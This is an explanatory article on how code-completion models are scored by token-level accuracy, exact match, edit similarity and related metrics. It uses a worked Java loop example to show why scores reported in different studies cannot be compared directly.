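# Exact match, BLEU and token-level accuracy in code-completion studies, and why their scores cannot be compared directly

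## What is scored when a model completes code?

Code completion is a feature of programming editors that suggests how to continue the code a developer is typing. The developer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. For most of its history, the feature offered a list of single names, such as the methods available on an object. Longer suggestions, shown as grey text in the editor, became mainstream only recently, according to *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025), which describes the completion models JetBrains runs in its editors. In Microsoft's editor VS Code, GitHub Copilot shows this "ghost text" at the cursor. It also offers next edit suggestions, which propose a change elsewhere in the file and, according to GitHub's *code suggestions* page, may span several lines.

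Researchers usually test code completion on stored code rather than by observing developers at work. They remove a piece of the code, let the model fill the gap, and compare its prediction with the original by a fixed rule. The three most common rules are token-level accuracy (the share of tokens predicted correctly), exact match (the share of completions that match the original in full) and BLEU, a machine-translation score that measures how many of the prediction's short token sequences also occur in the original. Each result depends on how much code the model was given, how much it had to produce, how the researchers split the code into tokens, and where the code came from.

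### The gap and the code around it

A test case begins with a position in a file. The code before that position is the prefix and the code after it is the suffix. *Challenge on Optimization of Context Collection for Code Completion* (Ustalov, Bezzubov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that JetBrains ran with Mistral AI, in which the "completion point" also includes every other file of the project. The code the model produces from this material is the prediction, and the code that counts as the right answer, usually what the programmer wrote, is the reference. *CARET* (2026), a study of completion in whole projects, writes y for the reference and ŷ for the prediction. Token-level accuracy, exact match and BLEU are calculated only from y and ŷ, so whether the predicted code compiles or runs does not directly affect them.

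Some studies give the model only the prefix. *Green AI* (2026), a study of the computing resources that completion uses, separates this left-to-right setting from fill-in-the-middle, where the model has both prefix and suffix, and describes the latter as closer to how people edit existing files. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) gives typical uses, such as writing the body of a function whose first line and return statement already exist, or supplying missing arguments in a call. Because language models write from left to right, Pavlichenko and colleagues cut training files into prefix, middle and suffix and rearranged them so that the suffix came first, then the prefix, then the middle. The model learned to write the middle last, with both sides already in its input. A suffix can reveal much about the missing code, making the same gap easier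 to fill than with the prefix alone.

### Tokens and subword tokens

A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, first splits the code into tokens. O'Reilly's *The Lexical Grammar*, an extract from the specification of the Java programming language, lists five kinds of token: identifiers (the names of variables, methods and so on), keywords, literals such as numbers, separators such as brackets and semicolons, and operators. The compiler discards white space and comments. The language's grammar determines the split, so x+1 always gives three tokens, with or without spaces, as Li, Deng and Nie (2025) point out in *TokDrift*.

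Language models use other units, called subword tokens. Their developers usually run an algorithm such as byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pairs in a large body of text. This yields a fixed vocabulary; Mellum's has 49,152 entries. A frequent word can be a single entry, while a rare name takes several, so the model can spell names that never occurred in its training data. Programmers invent names constantly, and Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2021) remark in *Improving Code Autocompletion with Transfer Learning*, a study at Facebook, that code introduces new vocabulary at a far higher rate than ordinary language does. *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code* (2025) gives getUserDetails as an example of the long names that byte-pair encoding often splits.

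Li and colleagues show a model's tokenizer splitting ".factorial" into ".factor" and "ial", although adding a space after the dot keeps "factorial" whole. Vocabularies also differ between models, and even Llama 3 and Llama 4 share less than half of theirs. A token count therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the researchers counted the programming language's tokens or a particular model's.

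Given the text so far, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around it picks one, often the most probable, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Later tokens in a completion therefore depend on earlier ones the model produced, including any wrong ones. The model also has to stop at the right point. Pavlichenko and colleagues found that their base model filled each gap with an average of about 16 lines, which fell to 7 to 8 after further training on completion examples.

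### One line of Java as an example

Suppose a developer is writing a loop over a collection named items and has typed this much:

```java
for (int i = 0; i < 
```

The reference is:

```java
items.size(); i++) {
```

The model's prediction is:

```java
items.length; i++) {
```

By the rules of Java the reference has 10 tokens and the prediction has 8.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
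|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | `items` | `.` | `size` | `(` | `)` | `;` | `i` | `++` | `)` | `{` |
| Prediction | `items` | `.` | `length` | `;` | `i` | `++` | `)` | `{` | | |

Both sequences start with the same two tokens and end with the same five, but those five come two positions earlier in the prediction.

A Java array stores its size in a field named `length`, whereas a list returns it from a method named `size`. If `items` is a list, the predicted `items.length` does not compile, and the developer must replace `length` with `size()`. The prefix may show that `items` is a list where the program declares it, or the suffix may show this through a call such as `items.get(i)`. This prediction receives quite different scores under token-level accuracy, exact match and BLEU.

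### How much code is missing

The gap in the example runs to the end of the line, but in other studies the model has to fill in less or much more. Bibaev, Golubev and colleagues (2022), in *All You Need Is Logs*, describe systems that complete single tokens, lines or entire methods. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, also includes whole classes.

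Ciniselli, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study on the Usage of BERT Models for Code Completion*, give unusually exact rules for cutting such gaps. They worked with Java methods and trained separate models for three sizes:

- **End of line.** They removed the last x tokens of a line, where x was a random number from 1 to one less than the length of the line, and never removed more than ten.
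- **Construct.** They removed the condition of an if statement or loop, the arguments of a method call, or the exception named in a catch clause, and left out any construct of more than ten tokens.
- **Block.** They removed the code between two curly brackets, provided it held no more than two statements.

The example line has 19 tokens, so the end-of-line rule would produce exactly its ten-token gap whenever the random number was ten or higher, which is half the time if all values are equally likely. The construct rule would skip this line. Ciniselli and colleagues illustrate the construct rule with a very similar loop header, over data.size(), but that header has 15 tokens between its parentheses when counted as Java tokens, which exceeds their own limit.

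They call the end-of-line task "token-level" prediction, while Bibaev and colleagues use "token-level" completion to mean choosing one name from a list. Token-level accuracy, by contrast, is a scoring method that researchers can apply to a gap of any size.

Scoring against a single right answer is harder to defend as the missing code gets longer. *CARET* argues that one reference line is a reasonable stand-in for correctness when the missing code is a single statement, because a statement has far fewer equivalent forms than a function body. For whole functions, researchers often run the code against tests instead. Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) do this in *DevBench*, a set of test cases from Microsoft whose completions average 11.7 lines, and they also report whether the first line matches the reference exactly. They put the length of completions in CrossCodeEval, an older benchmark,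 at one or two lines.

### Where the test cases come from

Most test cases are masked code. Researchers download finished programs from public sites such as GitHub, remove some tokens, and keep the removed tokens as the reference. Hellendoorn, Proksch and colleagues (2019), in *When Code Completion Fails*, call such collections synthetic benchmarks and remark that nearly all completion tools had been tested only on these. The code comes from real projects, and usually only the gap is artificial. A masked case doesn't show whether a developer wanted help at that position.

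Some masked cases imitate real work more closely than others. *Evaluating Package-Level Scoping Strategies for Repository-Level Code Completion in Pharo* (2026) simulates requests by cutting existing class and method names down to their first two to eight characters, then checks whether the full name appears near the top of the tool's list. These truncated names don't represent cases where developers use completion to explore unfamiliar libraries or recover from a misspelling. Ustalov and colleagues built 1,764 completion points from 102 open-source projects, using commits (saved sets of changes) in which programmers had inserted several lines at once, so the gaps at least come from revisions in which somebody was adding code.

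In DevBench the code itself is synthetic, which is not what "synthetic" usually means in completion research. Kumarappan and colleagues studied records of more than a billion completion interactions to find out where developers struggle, but released none of the code, for privacy reasons. Instead, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 wrote new programs of the same kinds, and human reviewers narrowed these down to 1,800 cases.

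Logged completions come from developers using completion in their editors. At Facebook, Zhou and colleagues recorded every accepted suggestion together with the rejected alternatives and the surrounding code. The reference is the suggestion the developer accepted. Such logs cover only part of what programmers type, because completion tools often don't suggest punctuation, literals or new variable declarations. Seven of the ten tokens in the example's reference are punctuation or operators, so only `items`, `size` and `i` could appear in such a log.

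The logs also leave out many of the cases where the tool failed. Hellendoorn and colleagues began with nearly 200,000 completion events in Microsoft's Visual Studio editor. Developers had accepted a suggestion in 24% of these events and cancelled 20%, presumably at least some of them because no suggestion was useful. The researchers kept only accepted cases with complete details, which left 15,245 from 66 developers. The models they tested were far less accurate on these cases than on masked code. Privacy also limits what logs contain. Those that Bibaev and colleagues collected at JetBrains contain no code, only measured features of each suggestion and its surroundings, such as the number of characters already typed. Researchers can use these logs to test how well a tool ranks a list of candidates, but not to test a model that writes code, because such a model needs the surrounding code as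 input.

Companies also keep private test sets, such as Facebook's logs and JetComplete, the set on which Pavlichenko and colleagues chiefly rely. JetComplete consists of masked code from open-source projects in 15 languages, whereas the logged completions of Hellendoorn and colleagues are publicly available. Privacy mainly affects who can check a result, since nobody outside JetBrains can run a rival model on JetComplete. To match real use of its editors, JetBrains chose the gaps with the same in-house tool that it used to prepare Mellum's training examples, but this may favour its own models over others that never trained on similar gaps.

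### How many metrics are in use

In *Evaluating Code Recommender Systems*, Borst and Sobernig (2026) reviewed research from 2017 to 2024 on tools that recommend code to developers. They counted 393 different metrics in the 92 studies they examined in detail, all of which had an evaluation as their main contribution. Only 53 of the metrics appeared in more than one publication, and in 62.9% of cases the researchers who used a metric had defined it themselves. The total is approximate because the two reviewers disagreed most often over metrics, as some publications report a questionnaire as one score and others report a score for each question.

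BLEU was the most common metric, appearing in 15 studies. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes a set of tests, appeared in 11. Accuracy and mean reciprocal rank, which rewards a tool for placing the right answer high in its list, appeared in 8 each. Exact match is not named among the 13 metrics that appeared in more than four studies, perhaps partly because publications use other names for it, such as "perfect prediction". Even scores reported under the same name may not be comparable, as Borst and Sobernig cite reports of up to six variants of BLEU that give different scores for identical data.

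They drew on a wider set of 405 publications to see which kinds of evaluation were in use, and identified 497 instances of evaluation. Offline evaluation, which scores predictions against stored cases with no developer using the tool, made up 70.0% of these. Online evaluation, which measures what developers do with suggestions during their own work, made up 1.6%, or about eight instances. The rest were experiments with set tasks and offline evaluations in which people judged the output or helped create the data.

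The review covers code recommenders in general. Completing existing code made up 18.5% of the operations in the 92 studies, compared with 53.8% for creating new code from scratch, so the ranking of metrics may differ among completion studies alone. Completion was the most common operation in the few online evaluations.

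## What does token-level accuracy count?

Token-level accuracy is the share of single tokens that a model predicts correctly. If the reference has N tokens, yₜ is the token at position t and ŷₜ is the model's prediction for that position, then:

token-level accuracy = (number of positions where ŷₜ = yₜ) / N

The model usually makes each of these predictions from the programmer's code, not from its own earlier predictions. *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as predicting each token of a test file from all the tokens the programmer wrote before it. The scoring program records whether a prediction was right, then replaces it with the true token before the model predicts the next one. Machine-learning researchers call this teacher forcing.

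In the Java example, suppose the model predicts `length` instead of `size` but gets the other nine tokens right. When it predicts the opening parenthesis, its input contains the correct `items.size`, not its own `items.length`. It scores 9 out of 10, or 90%.

When the same model runs on its own output, it writes `items.length; i++) {`. Only two tokens, `items` and the dot, match the reference position by position, so the score is 20%. This is harsh, because seven tokens would match if the comparison allowed for the two-place shift.

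The 90% overstates the quality of the completion in a different way, since a developer who accepted the whole line would still have to correct `items.length`. The score suits a tool that offers one token at a time, where the developer corrects each mistake before the next suggestion appears. It is less informative for the longer grey-text suggestions that editors now show.

Teacher forcing is convenient, however. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), a study of methods for changing what a language model has learned, explains that teacher forcing predicts all the answer tokens in a single pass through the model. Free generation adds one token at a time. Developers also normally train models on true preceding text, as *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) describes, so token-level accuracy tests a model under the same conditions as its training.

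### One guess or a ranked list

Researchers can also use the model's probabilities to measure how close the right answer came to first place. Suppose that after `items.` the five most probable tokens are:

1. `length`
2. `size`
3. `get`
4. `isEmpty`
5. `stream`

*Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) defines the rank of the right token as one plus the number of tokens with a higher probability. Here `size` has rank 2. Top-1 accuracy, which is the same as the token-level accuracy defined above, counts a prediction as correct only if the right token has rank 1. Top-k accuracy counts it as correct if the right token has rank k or better, so the prediction here is wrong at k = 1 and correct at k = 5.

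Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives partial credit. Each position scores 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, which makes 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth, and MRR is the average of these scores. If the other nine tokens of the example all rank first, the position of `size` changes the results as follows:

| Rank of `size` | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Top-10 accuracy | MRR, list of ten |
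|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.000 |
| 2 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0.950 |
| 8 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0.913 |
| Not in the list | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.900 |

Top-k accuracy counts a prediction as wrong if the correct answer is outside the top k. Under mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the score for such a prediction depends on where the list ends. *Modeling Programs Hierarchically with Stack-Augmented LSTM* (2020) uses a list of ten and gives 0 to any correct answer outside it, so rank 11 scores the same as rank 10,000. With no cut-off, rank 11 would score 1/11, or about 0.09.

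For lists of k suggestions, MRR is at least as high as top-1 accuracy and at most as high as top-k accuracy, but neither can be calculated from MRR alone. An MRR of 0.5 could come from a model that ranks the correct token first half the time and leaves it off the list otherwise, or from one that always ranks it second and so has a top-1 accuracy of zero.

The number of guesses allowed can affect accuracy more than the choice of model. *CodeGRU* (2019), a neural completion model for Java, reached 46.74% with one guess (k = 1) and 74.32% with ten (k = 10) on the same test code. An older model scored 39.26% and 69.12%, so going from one guess to ten raised accuracy far more than the new design did.

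The choice of metric can also change which model ranks higher. Karampatsis and colleagues compared a small neural network with an n-gram model, which predicts the next token from counts of short token sequences. On Java identifiers, the n-gram model ranked the right name first slightly more often (52.20% of cases against 51.41%), but the neural network ranked it in the top ten more often (74.13% against 72.37%). Their MRRs were almost identical, at 59.09% and 59.03%.

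Mächtle and colleagues recently used these measures outside completion, to study language models that reconstruct source code from compiled programs. They gave the models the correct preceding tokens at every step. On average, the right token ranked first in 84.5% of positions, in the top five in 95.6% and in the top ten in 97.0%. They used these figures to assess whether the models could produce the right code, and ran tests to judge the finished programs.

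### Easy tokens raise the average

Token-level accuracy counts all tokens equally, although some are much easier to predict than others. Hellendoorn and colleagues measured the difference by removing random tokens from C# files and having an n-gram model predict each one from the five tokens before it. The static version of the model used only counts from the training code, while the dynamic version also used the surrounding file, other files the developer had edited, and earlier completions.

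| Token type | MRR, dynamic model | MRR, static model | Share of tokens | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 89.6% | 61.0% | 57.1% | 1.05 |
| Numerals | 82.1% | 48.5% | 0.5% | 1.02 |
| Keywords | 72.9% | 45.4% | 10.8% | 4.27 |
| Identifiers | 67.4% | 15.8% | 32.1% | 9.61 |

Weighting the dynamic model's results by the share of each type gives an average over all tokens:

0.571 × 89.6 + 0.321 × 67.4 + 0.108 × 72.9 + 0.005 × 82.1 = 81.1

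The average is therefore about 81%, well above the 67.4% for identifiers. For the static model it is about 45%, nearly three times its result on identifiers. Both averages are MRRs, which also give credit for correct answers ranked second or lower, so they should not be read as accuracy.

The shares in the table add up to 100.5%. The paper's text gives slightly different shares, 30.4% for identifiers and 1.8% for numerals. With those shares the dynamic average is 80.9%, so the discrepancy hardly matters here.

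Identifiers make up about a third of the tokens in the table but, judging by the average lengths, about three quarters of the characters. Token-level accuracy counts a correct bracket and a correct identifier equally, although the bracket saves the developer one keystroke and the identifier saves nearly ten. In the running example, a model that predicted all the punctuation and operators but none of the three names would score 70%. In the logged completions that Hellendoorn and colleagues took from an existing public dataset, developers had used code completion only for identifiers.

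A model can score higher than another on all tokens but lower on identifiers. Karampatsis and colleagues trained one network on whole words and another on names split at capital letters and underscores. The whole-word network had the higher MRR on all Java tokens (71.01% against 64.05%) but the lower MRR on identifiers (37.20% against 45.28%).

The models that Mächtle and colleagues tested also did better on structure than on names. The correct token ranked first in 88.5% of cases for brackets, semicolons and commas, 76.3% for identifiers and 73.8% for keywords. Mächtle and colleagues attribute the keyword result to words such as `const` and `static`, which compilation discards. The order of difficulty therefore depends partly on the task.

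### What researchers count as a token

The average also changes when researchers count a model's subword tokens instead of the programming language's tokens. Suppose a reference has ten language tokens, and the tokenizer splits one of them, a long name, into four pieces but leaves the others whole. The model gets only the first piece of the name wrong. Teacher forcing then supplies the correct first piece, and the model predicts the rest of the name correctly, since the ending of a word is often easy to predict from its beginning. The score is 9 out of 10 (90%) in language tokens, because the model got the name wrong, but 12 out of 13 (92.3%) in subword tokens, because three of the name's four pieces count as correct.

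A tokenizer can also lower the score by joining easy tokens. If its vocabulary had a single entry for `();`, the running example would have eight tokens instead of ten, and the same error on `size` would give 7 out of 8, or 87.5%. Karampatsis and colleagues prevented such merges across programming-language tokens.

They also converted the subword predictions back into whole tokens before scoring. Their model marks the end of each language token with a special symbol. A search starts with the most probable subwords and extends the best candidates one subword at a time, multiplying the subword probabilities. Candidates that reach the end symbol are added to a list of finished tokens, which keeps only the ten most probable. Because the search ranks whole tokens, easily guessed word endings no longer inflate the score.

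Older models with a fixed list of whole words cannot produce a name outside the list. Hellendoorn and colleagues replaced every word that occurred fewer than ten times in their training data with one generic "unknown" token, which left a vocabulary of 75,913 entries.

Researchers must then decide how to score a position where the true name is unknown. Suppose `items` is missing from the vocabulary, the model predicts "unknown" there, and it makes its usual mistake on `size`. The example then has three possible scores:

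- 8 out of 10, or 80%, if an unknown name always counts as an error.
- 9 out of 10, or 90%, if predicting "unknown" counts as correct.
- 8 out of 9, or 89%, if the position drops out of the calculation.

The second rule gives credit for a prediction that no developer could use. Some researchers follow the third, according to the *Corrigendum and Supplement to "Improve Language Modelling for Code Completion"* (2020), and some also leave out grammar tokens that they consider meaningless. The corrigendum splits each name or value into a type and a content, and scores only the content, assuming the model already has the type right. In CodeGRU, the model has to predict only an identifier's type, not its name, so its 46.74% is hard to compare with the results of models that must predict names.

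### The CodeXGLUE test of 2021

*CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a public benchmark from Microsoft and several universities, standardized many of these choices. One of its ten programming tasks is code completion, and in part of that task a model predicts the next token from all the previous ones. The Python test set is 50,000 of the 150,000 GitHub files in PY150, and the Java test set is 8,268 files from the GitHub Java Corpus. Together they contain more than 42 million tokens.

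CodeXGLUE's *Code Completion (token level)* requires a prediction file with exactly as many tokens on each line as the answer file. Tokens are whole words and symbols, so a model that works in subword pieces has to join them first. The scoring program pools all the tokens in the test set, which gives long files more weight than short ones. It skips the marks for the start and end of a file and, in Python, for the end of a line.

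In the instructions' example, the true code is `import json` followed by `json.load(f)`, and the model predicts `import numpy` followed by `json.dump(open)`. Five of the eight tokens match, for a score of 62.5%. All three errors are among the four identifiers.

Programmers sometimes leave names, phone numbers and network addresses in their code, and Lu and colleagues did not want models to learn these. They kept the 200 most frequent string literals and the 30 most frequent numeric literals, and replaced all other strings with one placeholder and all other numbers with another. When a string has been replaced, a model only has to predict that a string comes next, not what it contains.

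The published baseline scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | PY150 (Python) | GitHub Java Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 61.94 | 58.92 |
| Transformer | 74.48 | 65.18 |
| GPT-2 | 75.90 | 75.40 |
| CodeGPT | 76.58 | 76.79 |
| CodeGPT-adapted | 76.60 | 77.73 |

The LSTM is an older type of neural network that processes text one token at a time, and the Transformer is the type behind current language models. GPT-2 is an OpenAI model trained on general text. CodeGPT has the same design but was trained on Python or Java functions, while CodeGPT-adapted is GPT-2 trained further on code. These are historical results from models with about 124 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

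Data preparation can also affect the scores. An earlier version of *CodeXGLUE* by Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) replaced strings of more than 15 characters with empty strings and used no placeholders. In that version, the LSTM scored 58.00% on Python, almost four points lower than in the later version, and CodeGPT-adapted scored 75.11%, a point and a half lower. All five models scored higher on both languages in the later version. The placeholders are the most likely cause, but the Python training set also shrank from 100,000 files to 95,000, so the comparison does not isolate their effect. CodeGPT-adapted's lead over the LSTM on Python fell from 17.1 points in the earlier version to 14.7 in the later one.

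### Separate scores for each type of token

Le, Rashidi and Andrzejak (2021), in *A Methodology for Refined Evaluation of ML-based Code Completion Approaches*, propose reporting accuracy by type of token instead of relying on one average. Their Code Token Type Taxonomy (CT3) labels each token in five ways:

- **Syntax type:** the token's role, such as variable, method call, literal or keyword.
- **Context:** the structures around it, such as a loop, a condition or a return statement.
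- **Origin:** whether its definition lies in the same file, the standard library, an external library or the language itself.
- **Length:** short for up to 3 characters, medium for 4 to 10, and long for anything above that.
- **Frequency:** how common the token is within its file.

In the running example, `size` would be labelled as a medium-length method call from the standard library, inside a for loop, and the loop counter `i` as a short variable from the same file. A program assigns these labels by analysing the syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the code fit together. The researchers then match the labels with a log of the model's right and wrong predictions and calculate a separate accuracy for each type.

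Le and colleagues compared two versions of a Transformer on a tenth of the PY150 test files. One version had a fixed list of whole words. The other used subword tokens, and its prediction counted as correct only if every piece was right. Overall accuracy rose from 66.87% with whole words to 71.21% with subwords, a relative gain of 6.5%. The relative gains were much larger for the token types that developers need most, at 34.1% for variables and 41.7% for literals. Accuracy on rare tokens rose by 48.6%. On long tokens they report an improvement of 2.09 times, though the subword model still got only about 32.1% of them right.

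The overall gain was small partly because more than half of the test items were not code that a developer types. The models also had to predict internal nodes of the syntax tree, such as a label indicating that a function call comes next. The subword vocabulary helped little with these items. Including them also makes the 71.21% unsuitable for comparison with CodeGPT's 76.58%, although both results come from the PY150 collection.

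CT3 separates the effect of a better model from the effect of many easy tokens, but researchers can't calculate it from a published average. They need the model's prediction for every token and a program that can label code in the language being tested. Le and colleagues released a labelled copy of the Python collection, so other researchers can at least calculate the same breakdown for new models on those files.

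## What does exact match count, and which choices change it?

Exact match is the share of completions in which the whole prediction equals the reference:

exact match = (number of test cases where ŷ = y) / (number of test cases)

Exact match scores each test case 1 or 0. In the Java example, the prediction `items.length; i++) {` differs from the reference `items.size(); i++) {`, so it scores 0, the same as an empty prediction. With the same mistake, token-level accuracy was 90% when the model received the true preceding code.

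*Better Call Grep* (2026), a study of completion tools that search a project for relevant code, defines exact match as strict equality between prediction and reference. But researchers often tidy or shorten the model's output before comparing it, and how they do this can change the score a lot.

### Spaces, comments and tokens

Suppose the model writes `items.size();i++){`, without the two spaces in the reference. Java treats both versions as the same code, but comparing them as text gives an exact match score of 0. *CodeEditor* (2022), a study of models that revise existing code, compares token sequences instead, so this prediction would count as an exact match.

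Other studies clean the text before comparing it. *Code2LoRA* (2026) tests models on completing assertions, the lines in a Python test file that state what a result should be. Its scoring program drops trailing comments, strips spaces from both ends and reduces each run of spaces to one. Under this rule, `items.size();  i++) { // visit each item` would match the reference despite its extra space and comment. The version without spaces would still fail, because the rule does not insert missing spaces.

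Deleting all spaces would solve that problem but create others. The strings `"New York"` and `"NewYork"` would become identical, although a program treats them as different values. In Python, it would also remove the indentation that determines which block a line belongs to.

### Where the output ends

Language models often keep writing after they have filled the gap. If a model correctly writes `items.size(); i++) {` and then adds a loop body, its exact match score is 0 when the whole output is compared and 1 when only the first line is compared. *CARET* uses the first line that is not a comment. *Code2LoRA* also keeps only the first line, and it cuts some outputs at the first comma or token because its targets have a median length of only three tokens.

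*Code2LoRA* reports exact match for the same models with and without this trimming, on projects that were absent from the training data:

| Model | Exact match after trimming | Strict exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 45.7% | 44.4% |
| All weights trained further | 51.4% | 14.8% |
| One small set of added weights | 47.4% | 7.5% |
| *Code2LoRA*, added weights for each project | 63.8% | 63.8% |

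The two models in the middle of the ranking usually ran past the end of the answer. Strict scoring moves the original model from last to second and leaves only first place the same, although *Code2LoRA* states that the ranking is unchanged.

Trimming represents an editor fairly if the editor also cuts suggestions at the end of the line. Otherwise it hides surplus code that the developer would have to delete. *From Output to Evaluation* (Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg, 2025) examined whether better training removes the need for trimming. Its further-trained Qwen2.5-Coder models scored better without trimming when the gap to be filled was complete lines. They still needed trimming when the gap was a random stretch of code, perhaps because such a gap has no natural end.

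### One attempt or several

A model can produce different completions for the same gap if the software picks each token at random according to its probability. Suppose the first attempt in the Java example is `items.length; i++) {` and the second is `items.size(); i++) {`. The score is 0 if only the first attempt counts and 1 if a match on either attempt is enough.

*CARET* shows how large the difference can be. On 2,124 Python lines, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a small open model, had three quite different results:

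- 33.47% with one attempt that always took the most probable token
- 31.97% with the most frequent answer among ten random attempts
- 44.73% if any of the ten attempts could match

The last figure is an upper bound, since picking the matching attempt requires the reference, which isn't available when an editor shows a single suggestion. *CARET* labels this figure an oracle score, but a paper that reported it simply as "exact match" would make the model look much better than it is in use.

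### A looser rule with the same name

In *EYEMULATOR*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used programmers' eye-tracking records to train code models. They report "Exact Match" for Java completion, but they also give credit when either string contains the other as a complete target span. They justify this by noting that a model may write the right code plus some of its surroundings.

By this rule, the correct loop header followed by an unwanted loop body would score 1. A prediction may also get credit for being part of the reference. The formula does not specify what makes a span complete. Read literally, it would give full credit for `items` alone, because the reference contains that word.

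Four of the paper's six models score between 99.3% and 99.7% on this measure, but this does not mean that they reproduced nearly every reference. Comparisons between the models may still be useful because the same rule applies to all six, though their scores are not comparable with strict exact-match scores.

Zhang and colleagues also define a "hybrid" exact match, which gives 1 for an identical prediction and 0.5 for one that is only part of the reference. In an earlier round of tests, their trained StarCoder model scored 79.90% on it. Its strict exact match score could be anywhere from 59.8%, if all the remaining predictions earned half credit, to 79.90%, if none did.

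### Why longer completions score lower

One wrong token is enough to fail a completion, so exact match tends to fall as the missing code gets longer. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability of getting all n tokens right is:

p × p × … × p = pⁿ

| Tokens in the gap | p = 0.90 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 98% |
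| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

If token errors are independent, a model that is right on 90% of tokens would complete 81% of two-token gaps but only 35% of ten-token gaps. Raising token accuracy to 95% would add 9 percentage points for two-token gaps and 25 for ten-token gaps.

Here p is accuracy under teacher forcing. A model that always takes its most probable token reproduces the reference only if it predicts every token correctly from the true preceding code. A single error fails the completion, so any later errors it causes don't change the result. The model must also stop in the right place, unless the researchers trim its output.

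Real errors are not independent, however, because some completions are hard throughout and others are almost entirely routine. If a model gets 100 tokens wrong across 100 completions of ten tokens each, its token-level accuracy is 90%. Its exact match is 90% if all the errors are in ten completions, but 0% if every completion contains one error. The formula's 35% lies between these extremes, and token-level accuracy alone does not show where a real model's exact-match score would fall.

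Tokens within a line also differ in difficulty. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two attempts at a line both contain the class name `ListCellViewAdapter` but pair it with different types, `ProgramData` and `MySchedule`, which are defined in different files. The rest of the line is predictable, so whether the line matches depends largely on the choice of type.

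In *Code2LoRA*, exact match generally falls as targets get longer, but not at every step. The original model matched 61.9% of targets shorter than three characters, 39.4% of those with 10 to 19 characters and 18.3% of those with 20 or more. The fully fine-tuned model did better on targets of three to five characters (69.0%) than on shorter ones (58.7%). Many targets are numbers, which are short but not always easy to predict, and the fine-tuned model did worse on them than the original model.

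Shorter targets can also make one test set look easier than another. The model with one small set of added weights scored 72.3% on a set of newer projects, compared with 55.1% and 61.3% on the two older sets. *Code2LoRA* attributes the higher score to the newer set's shorter targets, which had a median length of 7 characters instead of 12 to 13.

### Edit similarity

According to *IntelliCode Compose* (2020), which describes an early tool for completing whole lines, developers often accept a suggestion that is nearly right and then correct it. Exact match gives such suggestions no credit, so researchers often also report edit similarity, a score from 0 to 1 that falls as more edits are needed to turn the prediction into the reference. Lu and colleagues use both scores for line completion in CodeXGLUE.

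The usual formula starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed. It appears in *Dataflow-Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Repository-Level Code Completion* (2024) and *In Line with Context* (2026), among others:

distance formula: 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer string)

In the running example, both strings have 20 characters, including spaces. Turning `length` into `size()` takes six replacements, and the rest is identical, so the score is 1 − 6/20 = 0.70.

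*From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026), a study of completions that leave uncertain parts blank, also refers to Levenshtein distance but calculates something else. It finds the longest sequence of characters that occurs in both strings in the same order, though not necessarily side by side:

overlap formula: 2 × (length of the common sequence) / (total length of both strings)

The common sequence here has 15 characters, the 14 outside the changed name plus the `e` that `size` and `length` share, so the score is 2 × 15/40 = 0.75. The overlap formula never scores lower than the other formula, and a paper that uses it can report a score five points higher for identical predictions.

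A few other predictions show what each score rewards, assuming that `items` is a list and that only `i` should advance the loop:

| Prediction | Exact match, text | Exact match, tokens | Distance formula | Overlap formula | Correct code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `items.length; i++) {` | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 | No |
| `items.size();i++){` | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Yes |
| `items.size(); ++i) {` | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Yes |
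| `items.size(); j++) {` | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | No |

In a loop header, `++i` and `i++` have the same effect. But if the reference is `i++`, the distance formula scores the correct `++i` lower than the wrong `j++`, because changing `++i` to `i++` takes two edits and changing `j++` takes one. Edit similarity roughly estimates typing effort and doesn't include the time a developer needs to notice the mistake.

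Edit similarity is also often high when few completions are exact. On the same 2,124 lines, *CARET*'s method with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B reached an edit similarity of 76.08% but matched only 33.99% of the lines exactly.

The choice of where to end the output also affects edit similarity. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) describes an output whose first line equals the target but which continues for several more lines. The edit distance divided by length is 0.82 for the full output, a similarity of 0.18. Comparing the target with only the best-matching stretch of the output gives a distance of 0.

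Some papers also compare the identifiers alone. In the running example, the prediction shares two of three names with the reference, so precision, recall and their combined F1 score are all 0.67. With `++i` all the names match, but they would also match with `i--`, which makes the loop count in the wrong direction.

### Running tests instead

The main objection to exact match is that it gives no credit to correct code that is written differently from the reference. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) reports both exact match and test results for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks in which a model writes a Python function from a description. GPT-4 matched the reference in 5.5% of tasks (about 9) but passed the tests in 66.5% (about 109), so exact match rejected roughly 100 functions that passed. This is an extreme case because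 the answers are whole functions, not single lines.

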